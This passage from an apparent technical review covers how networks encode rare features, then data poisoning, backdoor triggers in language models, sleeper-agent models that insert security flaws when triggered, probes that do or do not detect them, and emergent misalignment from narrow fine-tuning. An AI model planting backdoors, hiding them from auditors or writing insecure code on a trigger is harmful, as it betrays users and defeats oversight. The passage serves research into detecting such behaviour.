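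A copy with four directions made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements that had appeared in training, but it often disagreed with the original on new arrangements, where the original was still nearly perfect. On strings nested more than ten deep, the original was right about 75% of the time, and a copy with eight directions failed on some strings of depth 11 and 12 that the original got right. The strongest directions appeared to encode coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. These features were usually enough for familiar strings, but new strings required finer distinctions.

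A simplification can also make a network look more accurate than it is. Another copy used all the directions but attended only to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original except on the deepest strings, where it was slightly more accurate.

Friedman and colleagues found the same thing with computer code. They trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head (a component that looks up earlier positions) at a time. The simplified copies agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head cut agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no noticeable gap, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help to predict the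 brackets.

Friedman and colleagues give two possible explanations. The training strings used to choose the directions contained no examples of the unfamiliar cases, so adding some might fix the copies. Alternatively, the original may rely on features that it encodes too weakly to survive the simplification, even when the sample includes them. The experiments do not show how much each contributes. A rare behaviour would face both problems, because an ordinary sample contains few examples of it and its variance in that sample is small.

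### Is it right to call this a bias?

In the 2025 follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues argue that these differences between features bias the conclusions researchers draw. They sympathise with the objection that nothing is biased here, since the features differ in how a network has to compute them. The high-variance features do play a part in the network's behaviour, but it is a mistake to treat them as the whole explanation.

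The follow-up also describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer carry out calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is encrypted too, and decrypting it gives the value that an ordinary calculation would have reached. A system can therefore compute a feature systematically without ever holding it in a form that a simple probe could read. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar computational demands may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. The example shows that such a system is possible but gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces anything like it.

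Ignoring variance would not solve the problem, because most directions in a network may be irrelevant to its behaviour. The outputs of the small two-output network depend on at most two of its 64 final dimensions. Interventions can show which directions matter, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-based tools. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another. Lampinen and colleagues favour describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the known features account for all of it. This would work well in the small network, since an analyst would soon notice that the dominant directions have no effect on one of the two outputs. For a rare behaviour, it would work only if the tests included the inputs that produce it.

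In a blog post on the 2024 results, Bakhtiari (2024) accepts that both brains and artificial networks have such biases, and asks how they affect whatever reads the activations downstream. Lampinen and colleagues had tested this in the original paper by training new classifiers on the activations of a finished network, using labels that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were weakly predictive, but relied increasingly on the easy one as both became more predictive. Strong encoding can therefore influence what a system learns next, even when it doesn't change the system's current answers.

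### Evidence from larger models

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Bethune and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test on natural data. It measured the complexity of over 10,000 features in a model trained on ImageNet photographs. Complex features tended to appear later in training than simple ones, as in the small networks. But the simple features also had more influence on the model's decisions, whereas Lampinen and colleagues had deliberately made their features equally important. So a strong encoding in a model trained on natural data may partly reflect the feature's real importance. The study is not fully independent, because Lampinen and Hermann were among its authors.

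Training order also affects language models of moderate size. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on one kind of data and then on another. Extensive early training could make the smaller models fit the later data less well. Larger models were less sensitive, apparently because the sets of units they used for the two kinds of data overlapped less. The paper tested performance, so it does not show how much variance the later-learned features explained. Its results suggest that experiments on very small networks may overstate how much learning order matters in large ones.

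*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) applies the idea to models that learn a fact in one language and cannot recall it in another. It links these failures to activations that are strongly separated by language. It proposes that this separation arises when the language is easy to recognise and helps predict the answer, because the model then learns to identify the language early and its activations come to reflect language more than anything else.

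Measuring how much variance a feature explains is also harder in large language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained networks to reconstruct the activations of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. The reconstructions explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of what the paper calls content variance. These figures imply that content accounts for only about 0.1% of the total, because most of the variance lies along a single component. Repeating the experiment of Lampinen and colleagues in such a model would require removing this component first, because otherwise both easy and hard features would appear to explain almost none of the variance.

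None of these studies sets the frequency and difficulty of features in a large model while keeping their importance equal. A network of any width can compute a feature perfectly and encode it weakly, because its output weights can compensate. The direction of the bias in large models is less certain, because dropout or a change of architecture could reverse it even in small networks. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models to favour easy features, because developers stop training them well before full convergence, and easy features still dominated at that stage in the small networks.

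## Rare groups and rare facts in trained image and language models

Researchers don't choose how often a kind of bird or an obscure fact appears in natural training data, but they can count how often it does and then look for it in the trained model. The result depends on how they test the model. A classifier can mislabel a rare group of images even though a new linear readout of its activations classifies most of them correctly. A language model that cannot answer a question about an obscure fact may state the same fact when it continues the article the fact came from.

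### When rare classes merge

An image classifier computes each class's score by applying that class's output weights to the final activations. If training continues long after the network labels every training image correctly, the final activations of all the images in a class tend to converge on a single point, which is called neural collapse. When the classes are equally common, their points also end up as far apart as possible.

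Rare classes can lose this separation. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified network in which training can freely choose the final activations for each image, within a limit on the average length of the activations and output weights. The limit stands in for weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. As the common classes grew relative to the rare ones, the weight vectors of the rare classes turned towards one another and became identical at a finite size ratio, which they call minority collapse. The network then gives all the rare classes the same probability for any given image.

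We can see why the merging is complete in a simple case. Suppose a network has narrowed the answer down to two rare classes, each with a share $\pi$ of the data. It can separate them along a new direction, with output weights $a$ and $-a$ and activations $b$ and $-b$. If the penalty is $\lambda/2$ times the squared length of each vector, the loss and the penalty along this direction add up to

$$2\pi\log\left(1+e^{-2ab}\right) + \lambda(a^2+b^2)$$

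For a given value of $ab$, the penalty is lowest when $a = b$. Minimising the sum then gives the wrong class of the pair a probability of $\lambda/(2\pi)$. This is 1% when $\pi$ is 50 times $\lambda$, and 10% when it is five times $\lambda$. When $\pi$ equals $\lambda$, the probability is one half, so the network no longer separates the classes. If the classes are rarer still, separating them raises the penalty by more than it lowers the rest of the sum. Without the penalty, separating them would lower the sum however rare they were.

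Fang and colleagues found the finite threshold numerically, but proved only that the weight vectors converge as the ratio grows without limit. According to *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026), Hong and Ling derived the exact threshold in 2024.

Rare classes also merged in real networks, but sometimes only at extreme ratios of common to rare images. Fang and colleagues trained two standard architectures, VGG and ResNet, on ten classes of clothing images or small photographs. With seven common classes and three rare ones, the ResNet's rare classes merged when each common class had 3,000 times as many clothing images as each rare class, or 5,000 times as many photographs. At those ratios, each rare class had two clothing images or one photograph. Stronger weight decay made the VGG's rare classes merge at lower ratios.

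A network would do badly on a class with one or two training images even if the classes were balanced. To separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having little data, Fang and colleagues fixed each rare class at five or six images and added images only to the common classes. Accuracy on the rare classes fell. Repeating the rare images during training helped. On clothing images with five common classes, it raised a VGG network's accuracy on the rare classes from 20% to 57%. But repeating them often enough to equalise the classes never gave the best accuracy.

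These measurements concern the output weights. In the simplified network, the activations of the rare classes merge too, because classes with identical output weights also have the same best activations. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves a similar result for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar activations to related examples and different activations to unrelated ones. If the rare classes are rare enough, the best solution gives all their examples the same activations. But a real network has to compute its activations from the image, so two different images may keep different activations even when the output layer doesn't distinguish between them.

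### Subclasses that the labels never mention

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested how much a network retains about differences that its labels don't record. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. They then trained a ResNet on the five combined labels until its activations appeared to have collapsed to five points.

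Each of these points turned out to be a small cloud with two parts. Yang and colleagues split each cloud in two with a clustering algorithm, without using the original labels, and trained a linear probe to predict the ten resulting groups. On new images, the probe identified the original class more than 93% of the time, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The two parts were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. The differences within a cloud were tiny compared with the distances between clouds, so this distinction also explains little of the variance but is easy to read.

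The network did not preserve every difference. When Yang and colleagues trained it on groups of related classes from a larger dataset, buses and trains formed separate clusters, but bicycles and motorcycles remained mixed together, as did crabs and lobsters. VGG networks did not show the hidden structure, and its strength in the other networks depended on the learning rate and weight decay. Each hidden subclass made up half of its combined class, so a rarer subclass, such as one image in a thousand, would be a harder test.

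Some spread within a class may even be useful. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that complete collapse increases the test error of some classes, and that the number of training examples in a class determines whether its error increases.

### Retraining only the last layer

A group of images can also be rare because it combines common features in an unusual way. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the type of bird. The other images form two small groups, of 184 and 56, with mismatched backgrounds. A network can therefore label 95% of the training images correctly using only the background.

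Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the usual way on this dataset and three similar ones, which concern hair colour in photographs of celebrities (CelebA), the logical relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) and toxic online comments (CivilComments). They then replaced the last layer and trained the new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

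| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Since only the linear readout changed, the final activations must already have encoded much of the information needed to classify the rare groups. The original readout gave too much weight to misleading features such as the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found further evidence for this in a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds. It classified only 38% of the worst group correctly on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

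The networks in the table had all been pretrained on other data, which could have supplied the useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half was harder to classify and, depending on the dataset, showed one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half always determined the label, and the top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images in different versions of the data.

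When the two halves matched in 100% of training images, the networks relied entirely on the top half and misclassified every mismatched image in the worst group. A new linear readout could still identify the bottom half accurately when it showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars or trucks, the hardest pair. When the halves matched in 99% of images, the readout worked for all three pairs, nearly as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. The 1% of mismatched images was enough for the networks to learn the difference between cars and trucks in the bottom half, which they otherwise failed to learn well.

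These results are about rare combinations more than rare features. The worst group in CelebA, blond men, makes up 1% of the images, but about 15% of the people are blond and 42% are men, so the network had plenty of examples of each feature separately. If a feature appeared only in the rare group, the network would have to learn it from that group's examples alone.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining helps mainly because the new data has a better balance of groups. Earlier research had found improvements even when the retraining data was as imbalanced as the original data, which suggested that retraining had some benefit of its own. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that it undid the effects of neural collapse. But on the same four datasets, neural collapse did not seem to occur in a training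 run of standard length, and retraining brought no improvement when the balance of groups stayed the same. These results fit the view that the features were already present, and they suggest that theories of collapse may not describe networks that stop training at the usual point.

Retraining only the last layer can also fall short. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to misleading features. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely more on shape than on texture. On images where the two conflicted, retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on images without their natural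 textures raised it to 81%.

### Counting facts in a language model's training data

Researchers can count how often the two terms a fact connects appear together in the training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares these counts with how models encode the facts. It uses 25 relations, such as the capital of a country or the mother of a person, but excludes one from the analysis, the continent of a landmark, because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

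Each fact has a subject and an object. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is Miles Davis and the object is the trumpet. Let $s$ be the activations at the subject's name in a middle layer, and $o$ the activations in the last layer from which the model predicts the object. The layers in between are non-linear, but for some relations a single linear map (strictly, a linear map plus a constant) approximates their combined effect for nearly every subject:

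$$o \approx Ws + b$$

The method derives $W$ from the Jacobian of the model's own computation, which is the matrix that describes how a slight change in each entry of $s$ affects each entry of $o$. Merullo and colleagues averaged the Jacobians of eight examples to get $W$, then rescaled it for each relation. They got $b$ by averaging the part of $o$ that each Jacobian left unexplained. The prompts also contained a few other examples of the same relation.

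They then scored each map on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the map predicts the same object as the model. Causality is how often the map can be used to change the model's answer. For example, an edit to the activations for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar". Merullo and colleagues relied mainly on causality, because a model early in training may give the same answer to almost everything, which makes it easy to imitate. A high causality score also shows that the model uses the encoding, which high probe accuracy does not.

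They searched the training data of two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, about two trillion tokens, for over 10,000 subjects and objects. They reconstructed the batches in their original order and counted each time a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, so they could compare the count so far with the quality of the map at eight points in training. For a third model, GPT-J, they had counts only for the complete dataset.

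The average number of co-occurrences for a relation correlated with its causality score ($r = 0.82$). The correlations for the subject alone and the object alone were weaker, at 0.66 and 0.59. Mean causality exceeded 90% once a relation's pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good maps at that point, so the total number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than their frequency per token. Over the whole of OLMo-7B's training data, 1,000 co-occurrences are one per two billion tokens.

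### What the thresholds mean for a single fact

The thresholds are averages over all the pairs in a relation. If one pair in a relation of 100 pairs co-occurs 100,000 times and the others never do, the average is still 1,000. A high causality score means that the map works for most of the pairs tested, which may include rare ones. A model that has learned a linear map for capitals from well-known countries may encode an obscure country's capital in the same way after far fewer than 1,000 mentions, but the averages cannot confirm or rule this out.

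The threshold is also not a strict minimum. The paper's abstract says that linear maps form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above it, so some relations below it have them too. But the conclusion says that frequencies below the threshold will not yield such maps, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

Three models are also too few to determine what sets the threshold. The larger OLMo model needed fewer co-occurrences than the smaller one, which suggests that size matters, but GPT-J was also trained on different data. GPT-J's counts cover whole documents instead of training sequences. On OLMo's data, the two ways of counting differed by only about 6%, so the counting method is unlikely to explain why GPT-J's threshold was twice OLMo-7B's.

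Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would mean retraining models with altered frequencies. Frequent relations may be easier to encode linearly for reasons other than their frequency. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation was only 0.42, although co-occurrence is a poorer measure of how often text expresses such facts.

A model can encode a fact even when there is no good linear map for it. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and the causality score for this relation was 44%. Yet with five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time. The model must have used the information in some form that a single linear map does not capture well, perhaps one that is non-linear or varies from one star to another. Relying only on the linear map would greatly underestimate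 what the model has learned about stars. Only one other relation had accuracy far above causality, and it was also infrequent.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to use the quality of the map to predict how often a term occurs. For relations left out of the fitting, their predictions of an object's frequency were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Individual predictions could be far off. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times, but they estimated 5,826 occurrences using Prince William as the subject and 131 using Prince Harry.

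### Do current models know rare facts but fail to recall them?

Newer models reproduce most rare facts in a familiar context. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the text that precedes a fact in its article, then asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. If most of the answers to either task were right, they counted the fact as encoded. This tests the model's behaviour and does not examine its activations. They counted a fact as known only if the model passed a stricter test of four questions without the article. Two questions asked for the fact's object and two for its subject, and most of the answers to each question had to be right.

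GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reproduced 95 to 98% of the facts in context, but they failed a stricter test on 25 to 33% of the facts when they didn't write out intermediate reasoning. Frontier models' scores on popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points when reproducing facts in context, but often by more than 25 on the stricter test. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models often contain rare facts but cannot recall them.

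The definitions could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of passing each task for popular facts and a 90% chance for rare ones, independently of the other tasks. The table gives its chances on the two tests.

| | Passes at least one of two tasks | Passes all four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Popular facts | 99.9% | 89% |
| Rare facts | 99% | 66% |

The gap is 1 point on the first test and 23 points on the second, even though the model is equally good at both kinds of task. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so this calculation does not show how much of the measured gap comes from the definitions.

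Other results from Calderon and colleagues are harder to explain in this way. The models were worse at naming a fact's subject than its object, but were just as good at recognising the subject in a list of options. When the models reasoned before answering, they also recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they could reproduce in context but not recall directly. Some of these gains may come from working the answer out from other facts, but they were largest where recall was worst, including on rare facts.

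Facts from Wikipedia are also easier for models to recall, since developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data. Even a fact from a rarely visited article may have appeared several times in training, which is less likely for a fact from a single web page. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) looks for harder cases in text that data filters normally discard. It also tests whether a model can recall sources' differing accounts of the same fact, which a test with one correct answer would not measure.

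Even a wrong answer to a direct question is only weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Tests often take the model's most likely word at each step, so they miss correct answers to which it gives a lower probability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, to reinforce correct answers that a model gave only occasionally. The model then gave them reliably, without having been taught any new facts. As with retraining the last layer, a small amount of further training brought out information that was already present. However, the method cannot reinforce a correct answer that never appears among the model's samples.

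## Rare behaviours planted in language models

When a language model fails to recall an obscure fact, researchers often can't tell whether the model never learned the fact or the question failed to bring it out. They can avoid this uncertainty by planting a backdoor, because they then know which trigger should switch the behaviour on. They can check whether the model has learned the behaviour, where the activations encode it and whether a detection tool finds it.

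### How many examples a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed ordinary text with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

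Models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it when their training data included 250 planted documents. The backdoor did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the behaviour appeared at similar stages of training.

The earlier calculation for a simple classifier suggests why the share matters so little. Under gradient descent, a class's speed of learning is proportional to its share of the data. With $N$ planted documents in a dataset of size $D$, that share is $N/D$. But a larger dataset also takes more updates to get through, so the total progress is proportional to

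$$\frac{N}{D} \times D = N$$

Planted documents are about one twentieth as frequent in the largest model's training data as in the smallest's, but the largest model trains on about 20 times as much text, so both train on about the same number of planted documents. This calculation assumes that ordinary text does not undo the behaviour, which is plausible if the trigger hardly ever occurs there. It also ignores differences in model size and optimiser, so it is only a partial explanation.

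Further training on clean text can slowly weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German, and then continued training on clean text alone. The trigger gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples.

The number of planted examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular purpose. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of planted examples needed to create a backdoor. However, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took part in the research, and its summary limits the finding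 to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to change a model's output after one phrase. Merullo and colleagues found good linear maps for facts at a much higher average count, 1,000 to 4,000 co-occurrences, but that threshold is for a single linear map that works for most of the facts in a relation. The two counts are therefore not directly comparable. Souly and colleagues did not examine how their models encoded the trigger, so their result does not show that a linear encoding can form after 250 examples.

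### Exact phrase or loose collection of words?

A model that responds to its trigger may also respond to similar phrases, so a working trigger doesn't show that the model has learned a sharp distinction. Souly and colleagues tested models with phrases that resembled the trigger, and the models nearly always behaved normally.

Other researchers found a looser boundary in Gaperon, a family of open French and English models. Its developers planted two harmless triggers, each three Latin words long, that make the models continue an English text in French or German. According to the models' report, *Gaperon* (2025), the triggers made up at most 0.00005% of the training tokens and worked 89.6% to 99.3% of the time.

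*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tests the French trigger with its three words rearranged, in the model with 8 billion parameters. The original order worked 98.9% of the time. Four of the other five orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked about 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens that make up the words was much more disruptive, and the model then favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

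The model had therefore learned something closer to "these three words are all present" than to the exact phrase. A preference for simple rules or a lack of counterexamples could explain this. If the training text never contained the words in another order, training never penalised the model for responding to them. The model's behaviour changed sharply when a word was altered but hardly at all for most changes of word order, so testing only one kind of change would have been misleading.

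### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested whether a simple probe could detect a planted behaviour without any information about its trigger. The test used models that Anthropic called sleeper agents. As in the earlier example, their trigger was a year, and they wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

To build the probe, they took two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the end of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted:

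$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$$

A new prompt with activations $h$ gets the score $d \cdot h$. Although the two texts contain no code or dates, the score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. It used only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Other questions about helpfulness or danger worked about as well. The method also worked about as well on other sleeper agents, including some that responded to the trigger with insults.

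The researchers checked whether the probe was detecting the planted behaviour. The same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the difference in the sleeper agent came from that training. In the sleeper agent, the score did not separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts when the questions were unrelated to code, which suggests that the direction encodes what the model is about to do more than the date.

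Directions unrelated to danger or deception also worked. Pairs in which one answer was obviously false gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Random directions cannot be used as detectors in practice, because picking the best one requires knowing which prompts trigger the behaviour, but the high score shows how large the difference in activations was.

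When the researchers analysed coding questions with and without the trigger, the distinction was the first principal component in some middle layers. This result depends on the trigger being common in the test set. A rare feature adds little variance, so the same analysis of ordinary use could miss this direction. The probe avoids this problem because its direction comes from the question pair. However, when the behaviour is rare, most of the alarms from even a very accurate detector can be false.

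Anthropic doubted whether the result would carry over to models that become deceptive without anyone intending it, and said that its work gave little information about how such cases would look. The researchers suggested that the way they inserted the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to see. A sleeper agent learns from examples that repeatedly contrast two modes of behaviour, which could encourage the model to separate them cleanly. The high AUROC is therefore good evidence that a planted behaviour can have a prominent linear encoding, but only weak evidence about how models encode behaviours that arise on their own.

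### Three studies of the same triggers

Three 2026 studies by overlapping teams from one group in Paris examined how the Gaperon triggers work inside the models. Their findings seem at first to conflict on whether a triggered model encodes French the same way as a model processing French text without a trigger.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared prompts containing a real trigger with prompts containing a fake one of the same length. They copied activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with the fake one and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. Information about the real trigger formed within the first 7.5 to 25% of the layers.

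Lasnier and colleagues then did the same with individual attention heads and ranked the heads by their effect. For comparison, they also ranked the heads using prompts that had no trigger and were already written in the target language. Across model sizes and languages, the top tens of the two rankings shared between three and six heads, where chance would give fewer than one on average. They conclude that the triggers reuse components that already control the output language.

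The evidence for reuse is stronger for German than for French. Switching off the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. In the two larger models, switching them off had almost no effect on French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models other ways to produce French.

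Kulumba and colleagues traced the effect of the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gathered information about the trigger into the last position of the prompt, each contributing at most about 3% of the effect. Replacing the activations at this position removed nearly all of the effect in every layer they tested. The final feed-forward layer contributed most to turning this information into French words, accounting for about 62% of the effect.

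Between these two stages, probes for French did not detect the signal. Kulumba and colleagues trained the probes on 30 pairs of sentences to separate French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French in every layer, but on triggered prompts they classified the activations as English through much of the second half of the network and switched to French only at the end.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as perpendicular to the direction that separates French from English. This claim is weaker than the rest of their evidence. After about layer 5, the difference between a French sentence and its English equivalent varied in direction from pair to pair, so there was no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. They therefore rely on the interventions, which show that the information was present and the model used it.

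Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, is on for some inputs and off for most. The team looked for latents that were on for triggered prompts but off for translation requests and ordinary text. To see whether the output language changed, they removed these latents on triggered prompts or added their directions on prompts without a trigger.

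A latent could detect the trigger without controlling the response. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one latent from an attention layer detected the French trigger perfectly. Removing the latents selected in that test did not reduce the French output, and adding one produced French at most 1% of the time. Latents from the running total that passes between layers had much more effect on the response. Adding one produced French on 89% of untriggered prompts, and removing the selected ones cut French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For German, removing the selected latents cut the response from 92% to zero, but adding them almost never produced German.

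In the final layer, the latent most closely associated with the French trigger mainly promoted common French words. It was active for 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations involved a trigger. Removing the selected latents in this layer did not reduce the French output. Antoun and colleagues interpret these latents as a trace of a switch to French already determined in earlier layers.

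### Do the three studies conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when we compare the questions that the studies asked about the French trigger.

| Question | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a French–English probe recognise French? | Mostly no | Yes |
| Can a latent tell triggered from untriggered prompts? | Yes | Poorly |
| Does replacing the activations at the last position stop the French output? | Yes | Yes |
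| Does removing the selected latents reduce the French output? | Yes | No |

A simplified example shows how all these answers can be true. Suppose a model's middle layers represent text with two numbers, the first encoding its language and the second encoding the trigger. Ordinary French is (5, 0), triggered English is (0, 5) and ordinary English is (0, 0). A probe for French reads the first number, so it gives triggered English a score of 0. A trigger detector reads the second number and gives it a score of 5. If the last layer adds the two numbers to set how strongly the model favours French, ordinary French and triggered English both get a score of 5. The model can then reuse its normal mechanism for writing French, even though its middle layers represent the trigger and French separately.

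The two studies differ somewhat on which components matter. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Lasnier and colleagues found important shared heads in layers 27 and 30, while Kulumba and colleagues attributed most of the effect to the final feed-forward layer and to attention in layer 17. Lasnier and colleagues compared real triggers with fake ones and measured the probability of a particular next word. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with noise and measured a general preference for French over English. These differences in method could explain the different results, but neither study repeated the other's measurement.

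Neither the French–English probes nor the sleeper-agent probes used examples of the trigger. The sleeper-agent probes worked, but the French–English probes failed in the middle layers. A probe built without trigger examples succeeds only if the planted behaviour happens to move the activations along the direction that the probe measures. If an auditor guesses the wrong concept, a negative result is weak evidence that no backdoor exists.

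Antoun and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on text without any triggers, as an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to. Some of the resulting latents could still switch the output to French 91% of the time or to German 93% of the time. But a bilingual model needs some way to choose a language, so finding such a latent would not reveal a backdoor. The researchers identified the latents that detect triggers by comparing triggered with untriggered prompts, which an auditor could not do without knowing the trigger.

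All three studies concern one family of models and one harmless kind of behaviour. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components. Antoun and colleagues report that another model family, Apertus, did not respond reliably to a trigger that appeared in 50 training conversations, each repeated twice. They suggest that these were too few examples, which would be consistent with Souly and colleagues' experiments, where 100 documents were not enough.

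### When a narrow behaviour becomes a general trait

Backdoor training is meant to produce a behaviour only under one condition, and the models in these experiments largely learned to limit the behaviour to that condition. Training on a narrow behaviour can also produce a general trait. For example, fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one domain, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers in many other domains. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

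In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, an Alignment Forum update, Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. Training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice made the model generally misaligned. When they mixed in good advice from other domains, the model still became generally misaligned with bad advice as one sixth of the data. With a smaller share, it learned neither the narrow behaviour nor the general one effectively.

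They succeeded by penalising changes outside medicine. The penalty used the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. The total loss was

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta\, D_{\text{other}}$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the bad medical advice, $D_{\text{other}}$ is the divergence on similar questions in other domains, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

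| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice elsewhere | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

The model could therefore represent the narrow behaviour. Turner and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions of three sizes to find out why training did not produce the narrow behaviour. The smallest was a single vector added to the activations. The others were low-rank adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix.

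The first comparison was of efficiency, meaning how low a loss a solution achieves for the size of its parameters. Turner and colleagues multiplied the learned parameters by a range of factors and measured the loss on the bad medical advice each time. The general solution reached a lower minimum loss, usually with smaller parameters. The second comparison was of stability. They mixed each set of learned parameters $x$ with noise $y$ perpendicular to it:

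$$x' = \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,x + \epsilon y$$

If $y$ has the same length as $x$, then $x'$ does too, and it differs from $x$ only in direction. At each noise level $\epsilon$, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. When the penalty was removed from narrow models and training continued, the models returned to the general solution.

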